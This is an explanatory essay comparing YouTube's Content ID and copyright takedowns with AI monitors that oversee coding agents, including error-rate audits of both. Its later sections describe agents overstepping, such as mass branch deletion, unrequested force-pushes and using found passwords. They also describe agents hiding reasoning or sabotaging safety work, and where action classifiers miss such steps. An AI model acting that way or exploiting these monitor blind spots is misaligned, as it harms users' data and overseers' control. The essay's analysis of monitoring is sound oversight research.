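# What automated copyright enforcement teaches about using AI to monitor AI

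## How do copyright filters and AI monitors work?

Automated copyright enforcement uses software to find copyrighted material online and then remove it, block it or collect money from it. The largest such system is Content ID, which has compared YouTube uploads with rights holders' files since 2007. AI monitoring is much newer. Companies that develop AI models now also run monitors, which are automated systems that read a model's actions, outputs or reasoning and flag or stop anything they classify as unsafe. The monitored model is often an agent, meaning an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or using websites. Copyright filters and AI monitors both sort more material than people could check by hand, and both make mistakes. Copyright filters have been in use for almost two decades, long enough for outsiders to have measured their errors.

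Sony Music Entertainment blocked the pianist Valentina Lisitsa's YouTube video of Bach's Partita No. 2, repeatedly and in 244 countries by her account. Sony claimed that 90 seconds of her performance was a recording by Glenn Gould. As Lebrecht reported in *Sony are hassling Youtube users* (2017), Lisitsa responded by overlaying the two soundtracks, which drift apart from the first second. Bach died in 1750 and nobody owns the partita, so although Sony could own Gould's recording of it, that would give the company no rights to Lisitsa's.

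The other flag concerns a coding agent that a user asked to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion would have been irreversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this case from the company's internal incident log as an example of what its monitor should block before the command runs. Unlike the copyright flag, this one would be correct, but the two systems work in similar ways.

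### Notices and Content ID

Recorded music usually involves two separate rights, one in the composition and one in the recorded performance. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026), a draft audit of Content ID, sets out how long each lasts. Protection of a composition now ends 70 years after the composer's death in both the United States and Europe, though older works follow different rules. A recording has its own term, typically 95 years from publication in the United States. Anyone may therefore play Bach's cello suites and post the result, but Sony owns Yo-Yo Ma's recordings of them (an example from *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, Berkowitz, 2022). A filter for classical music has to tell a user's own performance from someone else's recording by sound, even when the notes are the same.

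In notice and takedown, the older form of enforcement, a rights holder finds a copy and sends the platform a takedown notice, a legal request to remove or delist the copy. The platform has a strong reason to comply because, under section 512(c) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), it does not owe damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes what rights holders report and has a policy for dealing with repeat infringers. European law requires more. According to Arnórsson and colleagues, YouTube avoids liability there if it makes best efforts to obtain licences, uses state-of-the-art filtering, responds quickly to notices and prevents re-uploads.

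The copyright notice was designed for a person to write about a particular copy, but in some places it is no longer used that way. Google's search engine received more than five billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, compared with 250,000 notices a year a decade and a half earlier. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, sent over 3.2 billion of the 2025 requests. Google removed about 54% of the reported addresses. Another 35% or so were not in its index, and Google put those on a list that keeps them out of future results. It took no action on roughly 3%. Google discloses little about how it decides, but at close to 10,000 requests a minute, software must be handling most of the requests Google receives, as well as sending them.

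With Content ID, the platform searches for copies of protected works instead of waiting for the rights holder to notice them. YouTube built the system under legal pressure, in the year that the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. It works in four steps.

A rights holder first supplies a reference file, an audio or video recording of the work, and declares which rights it holds and in which countries. YouTube accepts only applicants that own exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that people often upload, according to its *How Content ID works*. Smaller labels and independent musicians can usually take part only through an intermediary that charges a fee or keeps a share.

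The software then reduces each reference file to a fingerprint, a compact description of its distinguishing patterns, and does the same for every new upload. Fingerprints can match despite some changes, so the software can catch degraded or altered copies as well as exact ones. But it can also mistake a pianist's own performance for Gould's recording if the pianist plays the same notes at a similar speed.

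Content ID then checks music for a matching recording. If it finds none, it looks for a matching melody, which lets a composer's publisher claim a cover version. One upload can receive several claims at once because different companies may have registered different rights.

Last, the system applies an action that the rights holder chose in advance, so nobody at the record label has to look at the match. The rights holder can choose to block the video, track its viewing figures, or earn money from advertisements on it, and the choice can differ by country. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out in *The Mistake So Bad, That Even YouTube Says Its Copyright Bot ‘Really Blew It’* that these steps lie outside the DMCA, so the statute's weak deterrents against false notices do not apply.

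The resulting flag, called a claim, is milder than a takedown. Claims usually don't affect the uploader's account, whereas a valid removal request brings a copyright strike against it, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*. Most claims also leave the video up. Rights holders made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025 and chose to earn money from over 90% of them, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* gives the same share for the second half of 2023. In the independent audit, Arnórsson and colleagues drew 2,186 claims with protected commercial recordings, of which 94.9% ran advertisements and 5% blocked the video. Lisitsa's blocked partita was therefore unusual. A wrongful claim more commonly diverts the uploader's advertising income and leaves the video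 up. However, YouTube blocks short vertical videos of one to three minutes while any claim is active, whatever the rights holder chose.

Content ID accounts for more than 99% of all copyright actions on YouTube, and only 4,454 rights holders actively used it in 2025. YouTube relies on the information they enter in the database. For instance, YouTube does not require the date on which a work's copyright expires, so rights holders themselves have to withdraw a claim when the work enters the public domain.

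### What AI monitors read and what they do

An AI monitor has no reference file, because nobody can supply a sample of every dangerous command an agent might invent. Developers therefore commonly use another AI model as the monitor and give it written instructions about what to flag. Content ID has a milder version of this problem with live broadcasts. Berkowitz explains that a live broadcast has no finished file to compare, so the platform must use a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort material into categories.

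One kind of AI monitor, the misuse classifier, screens users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with building a weapon. It has to check ordinary conversations too, so the amount of computing it uses matters a great deal. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier once added 23% to the computing needed to run its models. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on the small share that the light check flagged.

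An action classifier judges one proposed action at a time, before it runs. The best documented is the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which would handle the branch deletion above as follows.

The agent can read files, search text and edit files inside the user's project without a check by the classifier, since these actions either change nothing or are easy to undo. The classifier checks commands to the operating system, web requests and anything outside the project folder. A quick first pass answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reviews the same material and reasons in writing before it decides. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes the contents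 of files and web pages because an attacker may have planted instructions there. As a result, if the agent deletes "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed template for interpreting actions and users' intent, and more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs or sending code to production without review. Users can adjust what counts as trusted, what to block and what to exempt. The classifier checks each action against the block rules, then the exemptions, then what the user asked for. It treats anything the agent decided on its own as unauthorised, so a vague request to tidy up does not cover a mass deletion.

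A trajectory monitor evaluates a whole sequence of actions, whereas an action classifier evaluates each step separately. Evaluating the whole sequence makes it easier to detect harm spread over many innocent-looking steps, but the result tends to come late. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a version in which AI companies use monitors to check transcripts of their internal agents after the actions have happened, and human reviewers examine what the monitors flag. The concern is that an agent could use its access to sabotage the company's own work, such as its safety research.

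The remaining kind of monitor reads the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. The hope is to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, and Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls for such monitoring. Chain-of-thought monitors and action classifiers have different weaknesses. Anthropic observes that a model that hides its reasoning can still trigger a rule when it acts, and that reasoning may reveal a problem when the actions look harmless.

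Developers decide separately how a system responds to a flag, and they combine several responses. The mildest is to log the event for later review. A monitor can also warn the agent. When a web page seems to contain an attempt to hijack Claude Code, a separate detector adds a note telling the agent to treat the page with suspicion. Blocking stops a single action and lets the agent look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Anthropic's system pauses the agent and asks the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present. Misuse classifiers can also trigger a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model so that the user gets some answer instead of a refusal.

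### How to count the errors

A detector that answers yes or no is right when it flags something unacceptable (a true positive) or lets something acceptable through (a true negative). It is wrong when it flags something acceptable (a false positive, or false alarm) or misses something unacceptable (a false negative). The numbers below are invented and describe a monitor that checks 100,000 actions.

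| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe actions | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the detector flags, here 990 out of 99,000, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of unacceptable items that it misses, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 900 out of 1,890, or about 48%. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are unacceptable, here 1%.

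It may seem odd that a monitor with a 1% false positive rate is wrong in more than half its flags. The reason is that safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of them is still a lot of actions. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the false negative rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Suppose the same monitor moves to a setting with only 100 unsafe actions in 100,000. It catches 90 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so precision drops to about 8% even though the monitor has not changed. A false positive rate and a precision figure are therefore not interchangeable, and comparing two systems without considering their base rates means little. The false positive rate also depends on which actions the detector checks. Anthropic's classifier does not check routine edits, and adding them to the total would make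 its false positive rate look lower without reducing the number of false alarms.

With a given detector, an operator can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Mike Loukides writes in O'Reilly Radar that the only way to guarantee that nothing dangerous slips through is to reject everything. Anthropic tries to soften this trade-off with two passes: a first that flags readily and a more careful second that clears up the first's false alarms. Some operators knowingly accept false alarms. Over-blocking means stopping acceptable material or actions, whether by mistake or by deliberate choice.

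Arnórsson and colleagues distinguish between matching accuracy, which is how often a flag names the right work, and enforcement accuracy, which is how often the decision to flag agrees with who is entitled to what. Lisitsa's claim failed on matching because it named the wrong recording. In 2013, Michael Tiemann posted videos of the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka playing Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, and the Harry Fox Agency, which administers music rights, claimed the Prelude in C major (Tiemann, 2013, *Public Domain infringement*). That claim named the right piece but was wrong because nobody owns the piece, so better fingerprinting would not have helped.

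AI monitors can fail in a similar way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier correctly recognised the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. A monitor can recognise a deletion much as a copyright filter can recognise a prelude, but permission depends on what people agreed to, and the material the detector reads may not show that.

### Which part corresponds to which

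| Part | Content ID | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched | The uploader | The agent, or the user in the case of a misuse classifier |
| Who decides what to flag | The rights holder, through reference files and ownership data | The rule-writer, usually the developer, with additions by the customer |
| Who runs the detector | The platform | The AI developer |
| What the detector compares an item with | Fingerprints of reference files | Written rules and the user's instructions |
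| What can follow a flag | Earn, block or track | Log, warn, block, pause or fall back |
| Who bears the cost of a false alarm | The uploader | The person who wanted the work done |

An action classifier also resembles Content ID in its timing, since both act before an action takes effect or an upload is published. Reviewing old transcripts is closer to a takedown notice, which arrives after publication.

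Of the roles in copyright enforcement, the rights holder has the least similar counterpart in AI monitoring. On YouTube, the rights holder is an outside company that can make money from a claim, even a wrong one. An AI developer mostly writes its own rules and earns no advertising revenue when its monitor stops an agent. The uploader is also an imperfect match, because an uploader both takes the action being checked and suffers from a false alarm, while an AI agent takes the action and the person it works for suffers from the false alarm.

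No published work appears to compare copyright filters with AI monitors. The closest comparisons draw on social media moderation. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) argues that generative AI has repeated many of the harms of that moderation, and that researchers have studied excessive blocking by AI systems less than insufficient blocking. Tech Policy Press' *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn From the Techlash* recalls that early moderation teams, working without enough cultural context, enforced both too much and too little. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, offer lessons to AI companies. Srikumar and Nguyen draw on cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. The comparison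 here combines audits and transparency reports on copyright filters with the figures that developers and researchers have published for AI monitors.

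## How often does copyright enforcement flag lawful material?

YouTube publishes how many claims rights holders make each year, but not how many are wrong. Counting disputes is not a reliable way to measure errors, because uploaders contest only a small fraction of claims, and the claims they don't contest may also be wrong. A better method is to upload music whose legal status is known and see whether Content ID flags it.

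Kaiser, a music professor, tried this on a small scale in 2018, after a video about a project, with musical examples playing in the background, drew a claim in less than three minutes. The claim was on a 1962 recording of a 17th-century piece by Biber that was free to use under German law. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, Kaiser then opened a test account, uploaded more copyright-free excerpts and soon had claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner. A handful of uploads can show that wrongful claims are easy to provoke, but not how common they are. Arnórsson and colleagues took the same approach with thousands of uploads.

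### The audit's design

The researchers prepared 15,740 videos, each a blank screen with a piece of music as its soundtrack. YouTube's programme for researchers gave them a larger upload allowance than usual. They kept every video private so that any flag had to come from the automated system, not from an outsider's complaint. They also captured the data that YouTube sends to an uploader's page, which showed who had made each claim, whether it concerned the composition or the recording, and in which countries it applied. The same data showed when Content ID had finished scanning a video, so the researchers could distinguish videos it had cleared from those it had not yet checked.

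The first sample contains 4,000 copyrighted commercial recordings. The researchers drew them from 907,473 Spotify tracks covering 6,201 genres, and made sure to include both obscure and popular tracks. Each upload contained a 30-second preview clip. A filter that enforced every copyright would flag all 4,000.

The second sample consists of 790 classical recordings that Content ID should not flag. The compositions date from 1521 to 1921 and are in the public domain. The performances carry Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions. Almost half (378) are concert recordings released by the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. Other sources were Bernd Krueger, who produces piano pieces with notation software, and Kimiko Ishizaka, whose recording of Bach had already drawn the mistaken claim that Tiemann complained about in 2013.

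Many of these performances are still under copyright, and reuse is lawful because of the licence. The researchers therefore call the sample "non-claimable" instead of unprotected. YouTube's rules allow Content ID claims only on material to which the claimant has exclusive rights. Nobody has exclusive rights to a recording that is licensed to everyone, so every flag in this sample is an error under those rules.

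The third sample tests whether claims apply only in countries where a composition is under copyright. It consists of 630 compositions, all still under copyright in the European Union but only some in the United States.

The results for the first two samples were as follows.

| | Protected recordings | Classical recordings exempt from claims |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 4,000 | 790 |
| Flagged | 2,186 (54.65%) | 359 (45.44%) |
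| Not flagged | 1,814 (45.35%) | 431 (54.56%) |
| Claims that named the right work | 2,141 of 2,186 (97.9%) | 386 of 417 (92.6%) |

The classical sample has more claims than flagged videos because several companies can claim the same upload. For that sample, "the right work" means the right composition.

### Two error rates of about 45%

Content ID missed 45.35% of the protected recordings (false negatives) and wrongly flagged 45.44% of the exempt ones (false positives). The two rates are close by coincidence, since they come from different uploads and have different causes. If more independent labels registered their music, Content ID would miss fewer protected recordings, but its false positive rate might not change at all. More careful checks of ownership data by YouTube would lower the false positive rate and leave the false negative rate roughly the same.

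*Out of Tune?*, a public conference abstract of the same project by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, gives an over-enforcement rate of 45% and an under-enforcement rate of 45%. Neither figure means that 45% of Content ID's claims are wrong, though the matching rates could be misread that way, especially when they appear rounded and side by side.

The audit cannot measure precision, the share of claims that are correct, for YouTube as a whole. Across the two samples combined, 2,186 of the 2,545 flagged videos were flagged correctly, or 86%, but that figure reflects the researchers' choice to upload about five times as many protected recordings as exempt ones. With equal numbers and the same error rates, precision would have been about 55%. Precision on YouTube depends on the mix of music that people upload, and openly licensed classical recordings are presumably a small part of it.

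The miss rate needs a similar adjustment, because the 4,000 recordings represent the tracks available on Spotify, most of which few people play. In the United Kingdom, the top 1% of tracks account for 75% to 80% of streams, according to a government-commissioned study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite. People who put music in their videos probably favour well-known songs, and Content ID flagged popular tracks far more often than obscure ones. It therefore probably misses much less than 45% of the protected music in real uploads.

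### Why Content ID misses protected music

The audit's central finding is that Content ID is good at recognising music (high matching accuracy) but much worse at establishing who is entitled to what (low enforcement accuracy).

To measure matching accuracy, the researchers compared the title and artist on each claim with those of the track they had uploaded. Simple text comparison confirmed 1,989 of the 2,186 claims on protected recordings as correct. A language model, GPT-5.4, judged the remaining 197, where the title might be in another language, for instance. It accepted 152 and rejected 45. Because the researchers had told the model to accept a different version of the same song, some of the 152 may name the wrong recording. Even if all 152 did, matching accuracy would still be 91%.

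A high score on the flags that Content ID issued does not rule out a technical failure in the cases where it stayed silent. It might simply have failed to hear 1,814 tracks that were in its database. The audit cannot check this directly, because YouTube does not reveal which reference files it holds. Instead the researchers asked how much difference such failures could make. They used the formula

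effective enforcement = matching accuracy × flag rate / α

where α is the share of tracks that the software can detect when it has a usable reference file. They took the range for α from a 2007 study in which Google engineers tested a similar system. With full tracks it was 0.997, and with degraded audio and ten-second clips it was about 0.90. The lower value gives 0.979 × 0.5465 / 0.90, or 59.5%. So even on the pessimistic assumption, about 40% of the detectable protected recordings received no correct flag.

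The test takes its key number from an old experiment, so it would not settle the matter alone. Comparing record labels provides better evidence. Content ID flagged about 90% of the recordings published by the three major companies (Universal, Sony and Warner) and their subsidiaries, but only about 51% of those from other labels. The same software processed similar clips from both groups, so if it were unable to recognise nearly half of all recorded music, it should have missed more of the major-label recordings too.

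Popularity explains part of the pattern. Independent-label tracks at the top of Spotify's popularity scale were 67 percentage points more likely to be flagged than those at the bottom. For the major labels, the difference was only about 25 points, because Content ID flagged even their obscure recordings. Among tracks of average popularity, the gap between the two groups was still 32 points after controlling for the country in which each recording was registered. These results fit the explanation that the major labels register nearly everything they own, while independent music is registered selectively.

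Registration is harder for a small label. Only 7,626 companies and organisations have direct access to Content ID, and everyone else has to go through an intermediary. DistroKid charges $4.95 a year for each single and keeps 20% of the advertising revenue that Content ID collects. CD Baby charges no separate fee but keeps 30%. An annual fee can easily exceed what a little-known track would earn. Some intermediaries belong to the major labels, which helps explain why the majors' names appear on 36% of the claims in the sample although they published fewer than 15% of the claimed tracks.

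A missed recording may not always be a failure. The musician may be unable to afford registration, may never have heard of Content ID, or may be happy for people to use the music, and the audit cannot distinguish between these cases. Rights holders complained to the US Copyright Office, whose 2020 review recorded one objection that under YouTube's policy "the little guy need not apply". At least some of the missing coverage is therefore involuntary, but nobody knows how much.

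How well an AI monitor scores depends on what the test measures. A test that checked only whether Content ID recognised the music it flagged would have scored it at 98%, but would not have revealed the missing half of independent music or the wrongful flags on classical recordings.

### Why it flags music that nobody may claim

Arnórsson and colleagues attribute the wrongful flags largely to ownership data that rights holders enter and YouTube does not verify. Their evidence is strongest for claims on compositions, which made up 122 of the 417 claims in the exempt sample.

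A composition claim includes a description of the reference recording and the title and writers of the composition that the claimant says it controls. The two should match, but in 78 of the 122 claims, GPT-5.4 judged that they described different works. Content ID had matched the right composition in 109 of the claims, yet 71 of those had ownership data for something else. One piece by Joseph Haydn, who lived more than two centuries ago, was credited to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Checking the composer's name might have caught that error.

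Some of these entries look deliberate, and one claimant appears in 81 of the 417 claims. The conference abstract went further and attributed the over-enforcement to copyright trolls, who assert rights in order to extract money. That explanation seems too simple, because the detailed results show that most of the claims were of another kind.

The other 295 claims, about 71% of the total, concerned recordings, and all of them were for a recording other than the one the researchers had uploaded. In their example, Content ID might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by a different artist. Lisitsa had the same trouble when Sony claimed her playing as Glenn Gould's.

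This complicates the central finding of 92.6% matching accuracy for classical music, which counts a claim as correct if it names the right composition. That test is right for a claim on a composition, but a claim on a recording asserts that the uploader used a particular performance, and by that test none of the 295 was correct. The researchers acknowledge that Content ID is poor at distinguishing a new classical performance from one already in its database, and they think this is mainly why the major labels appear among the claimants.

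The researchers could see the labels on reference files but could not listen to the files. In some of the 295 claims, Content ID may have matched the sound correctly but reported the wrong name because somebody had registered an openly licensed performance under another artist's name. Still, the conclusion that the matching works and the errors come from the data holds much better for commercial recordings than for classical performances. For classical performances, YouTube would need both better data and software that can tell two pianists apart.

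### Claims that apply in the wrong country

The United States generally protects older compositions for 95 years from publication, whereas the European Union counts 70 years from the composer's death. Shostakovich's music is under copyright in the EU until 2045. In the US, his First Symphony, published in 1927, is in the public domain, but his Fifth, published in 1939, is still protected. Each claim lists the countries in which it applies, so a correct claim on the First Symphony would cover the EU and leave out the US.

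Content ID checks for recordings first, so a claim on the recording can hide a claim on the composition. To get around this, the researchers altered existing YouTube recordings by removing high frequencies and changing the pitch, aiming to spoil the recording's fingerprint but leave the tune recognisable. They repeated the process up to six times for each recording. Of 4,707 recordings, 1,820 eventually drew a claim on the composition and 1,519 drew no claim. The remaining 1,368 still drew claims on the recording after every alteration.

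The researchers also needed to know which compositions were still protected in the United States, which can depend on where a work first appeared, whether it carried a copyright notice and whether anyone renewed the registration. A definitive answer usually requires an expensive lawyer, so they used three approximations instead, which were the year of publication, the copyright notes on an online library of scores, and GPT-5 with web search. At least two of these gave an answer for 626 of the 630 compositions, and they disagreed in substance on only 25. The GPT-5 check cost less than $0.50 per composition, so a company of YouTube's size could afford to run something similar.

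The final sample has 1,696 claims, each linking a composition to one entry in Content ID's database. Of the 641 claims on compositions out of US copyright, 315 (49%) applied in the United States, though none would have if the country lists followed the law. Among claims on compositions still under US copyright, 62% applied there.

Part of the 13-point difference arises because rights holders treat some composers differently from others. Among works by the same composer, the difference was between 6 and 9 points, depending on how the researchers determined copyright status. Once someone claims a composer's music, whether a particular piece is still protected has little effect on the country list, probably because rights holders set the countries for a whole catalogue at once and do not revisit them for each piece. Google's software is not at fault, because the analysis includes only claims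 that named the right composition.

The 49% is a share of claims, and the sample excludes compositions that drew no composition claim, so the figure does not measure how much of all US public-domain music Content ID flags. One work can also appear several times, for instance when its movements have separate entries. Of the claims on protected works, 38% left out the United States, but this does not show a failure to enforce, because another publisher may hold the American rights.

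### What the audit leaves open

Classical music is unusually hard for a filter because hundreds of musicians record the same notes and most of the repertoire is in the public domain. Berkowitz observes that the filters were not designed to distinguish a record label's recordings from those that freelance musicians share online. A false positive rate of 45% for this material is almost no help in estimating how often filters wrongly flag home videos with no music or songwriters performing original songs. Classical music was still a sensible choice because it gave the researchers hundreds of recordings for which they could be sure that a flag was wrong.

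The sampled recordings may also be somewhat more likely to be flagged than a typical classical upload. Many of the museum's recordings contain a whole sonata or quartet, which gives Content ID several movements to match. The researchers counted the sections and report that accounting for them did not substantively change the results.

More importantly, the audit did not test fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, commentary and parody. A blank video with an unaltered soundtrack does not raise that question. The researchers could look up or approximate the right answer for every upload from records, whereas fair use depends on what the uploader does with the material and why. The audit therefore covers the errors that should be easiest for a filter to avoid. Content ID is unlikely to do better on harder cases, but these figures do not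 measure how much worse it does.

The paper is also a preliminary conference draft, dated 7 July 2026 and marked as not for citation or circulation, so its numbers may change. No later public version appears to exist. The project is public, though, since the conference abstract gives the same two headline rates and Bechtold presented the work in August 2025 at a meeting covered by Tushnet (2025), in *IPSC*. The researchers tested the first two samples in late 2023 and the third in early 2025, and YouTube may have changed its system since.

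### Takedown notices in 2013

Before this audit, the best-known figures on mistaken copyright enforcement were about takedown notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) combined interviews and surveys of more than three dozen platforms and rights holders with two studies of the notices. The larger study used a random sample of about 1,800 requests from some 108 million sent to Google Search over six months in 2013.

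The researchers judged about 28% of the requests to be of questionable validity. In roughly one request in 25, the targeted material was plainly not the work the sender said it was. These matching errors were the most clear-cut fault the study found. Other requests raised doubts that were harder to resolve, such as whether the notice identified the material well enough or whether the use might be fair. Both software and people made mistakes.

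The study's critics objected that the sampled requests all went to one company's search engine, which attracted automated senders on a scale that few other services faced. A random sample of 1,800 requests gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, but it cannot show whether the notices that a photographer writes by hand to a small web host are better or worse. Urban and colleagues found in their own interviews that many platforms received relatively few notices and still processed them by hand, so the objection has force against applying the 28% figure to takedown notices in general.

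This objection is weaker against the study itself. The researchers said that the requests were questionable, not that the targeted material was lawful. They had the notice and the page it pointed to, but no court had ruled on either, and a badly drafted notice can still target a pirated copy. They also stressed how much practice varied between platforms and warned against a single remedy for all of them.

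The 28% is the share of requests sent that were doubtful, which relates to precision. The 45.44% from the Content ID audit is a false positive rate, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

The older figure is also a poor guide to the present because Google's search engine now receives far more requests than it did in 2013. In 2025, Google took no action on a small share of reported addresses, but that share is not an updated error rate because it counts only what Google turned down. A platform that risks liability for refusing a valid notice has reason to accept doubtful ones.

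### Parodies and other judgments about context

The Content ID audit left out parody, among other uses. In *'This Video is Unavailable'*, Erickson and Kretschmer (2018) tracked 1,839 user-made music video parodies on YouTube to see which ones disappeared. They first collected the data in January 2012 for a UK Intellectual Property Office consultation, when the United Kingdom was considering whether to let people make parodies without permission.

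Rights holders had said they wanted control over parodies because a parody might harm an artist's reputation or compete with the original song. If they acted on those concerns, removals should have been more common among hostile parodies or parodies of commercially successful songs. Erickson and Kretschmer found that neither potential harm to reputation nor the popularity of the original track predicted removal, but the genre of the music and the production values of the video did.

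This does not give an error rate, because the researchers did not determine which of the 1,839 parodies were lawful. It does suggest that removals had little to do with what rights holders thought important. A parody's legality can depend on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and neither can be determined from its genre or production quality.

The study could not establish what caused the pattern. A record company with a strict policy might specialise in certain genres, or a filter might recognise some kinds of soundtrack more easily than others. From outside, a removal a lawyer considered carefully looks much like one software carried out on a standing instruction. According to *This Video is Unavailable*, YouTube's automated and opaque systems made it difficult to work out how rights holders were behaving.

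## How often do AI monitors raise false alarms?

Outsiders had to design their own test of Content ID because YouTube does not publish its error rate. In March 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published some error figures for its own AI monitor, the action classifier in Claude Code, reporting how often it blocks safe actions and how often it lets dangerous ones through. The classifier is part of auto mode, in which software approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on the company's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, so the classifier's errors now affect a lot of ordinary programming work.

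### What the classifier reads

Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch agents that overstep while trying to help. An overeager agent might use a password it happened to find, or delete something that seemed to be in the way. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as its own. Neither case involves hostile reasoning that a monitor could look for.

Anthropic tested versions of the classifier that received more or less than the user's messages and the agent's commands. The version that also received the agent's commentary and the results of its commands did worse on real cases of overstepping, perhaps because a longer transcript leaves more room for the agent's own framing. The version that received only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't distinguish a deletion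 the user ordered from one the agent decided on itself.

A monitor that doesn't see the results of an agent's earlier queries can miss forbidden actions. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on whether they would approve or block actions proposed by three coding agents. Some of the actions would have cancelled other people's computing jobs. Even when the instructions stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the models approved 60% of the forbidden cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. When the researchers added the results of the agent's earlier queries, which could show who owned each job, the models approved only 4%.

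Anthropic may still be right to withhold the results, because Yang and colleagues did not test inputs containing the planted instructions that Anthropic wants to keep out. A developer can also supply selected facts without passing on everything the agent read, as Anthropic now does in some cases. Its classifier now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the user's machine.

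Sometimes an AI monitor can't tell whether a command is safe even from the full conversation. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a separate file in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command destroyed something important, and made a safe version of each with the same request and command. An AI approver that read the whole conversation blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated workspace that they could restore, and gave the approver a report of what had happened. With the report, it blocked 1% of the safe versions and 84.3% of the harmful commands. Auto mode, running with an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked only 3.9% of the safe versions, but it also blocked few of the harmful commands.

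### Error rates of the two stages

Auto mode's quick first stage leans towards blocking, and its slower second stage makes the final decision on whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overstepping, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

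| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 actions were safe, the first stage stopped about 850 safe actions and the second released all but about 40 of them, removing about 95% of the false alarms. The second stage also released about 11% of the overstepping actions that the first had caught. That is a reasonable trade-off for work that is easy to undo, but a poor one if a single miss could wipe out a company's customer records.

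The 17% comes from a small sample, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since March. The 0.4% comes from one company's employees, so a team doing different work may see more or fewer false alarms. The 0.4% also isn't evidence that auto mode is a hundred times more accurate than Content ID, because Content ID's 45% false positive rate came from classical recordings that were unusually hard to judge.

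### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a project. The agent then decides to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, though the user didn't ask for that. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

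Copyright filters make a similar error when they identify the work correctly but get the rights wrong, as with the claim on Ishizaka's performance of a Bach prelude. But Content ID tends to flag lawful music because it accepts rights holders' claims too readily, whereas Anthropic's classifier let dangerous actions through because it accepted weak evidence of consent.

The missing facts also differ. The copyright status of a prelude is usually on record somewhere, so YouTube could look it up. A user who asks for old branches to be deleted may never have thought about the copies on the shared server, and then there is no decision to look up. But an AI monitor can ask the user, who is often still at the keyboard.

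Yang and colleagues tested how much stating the permission helps. Their benchmark gives agents routine clean-up tasks and defines exactly which items they may change. In one task, the user asks for the removal of old experiment files but does not mention that the agent may remove only the user's own files. The three agents proposed 143 forbidden actions in all. For 132 of them, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

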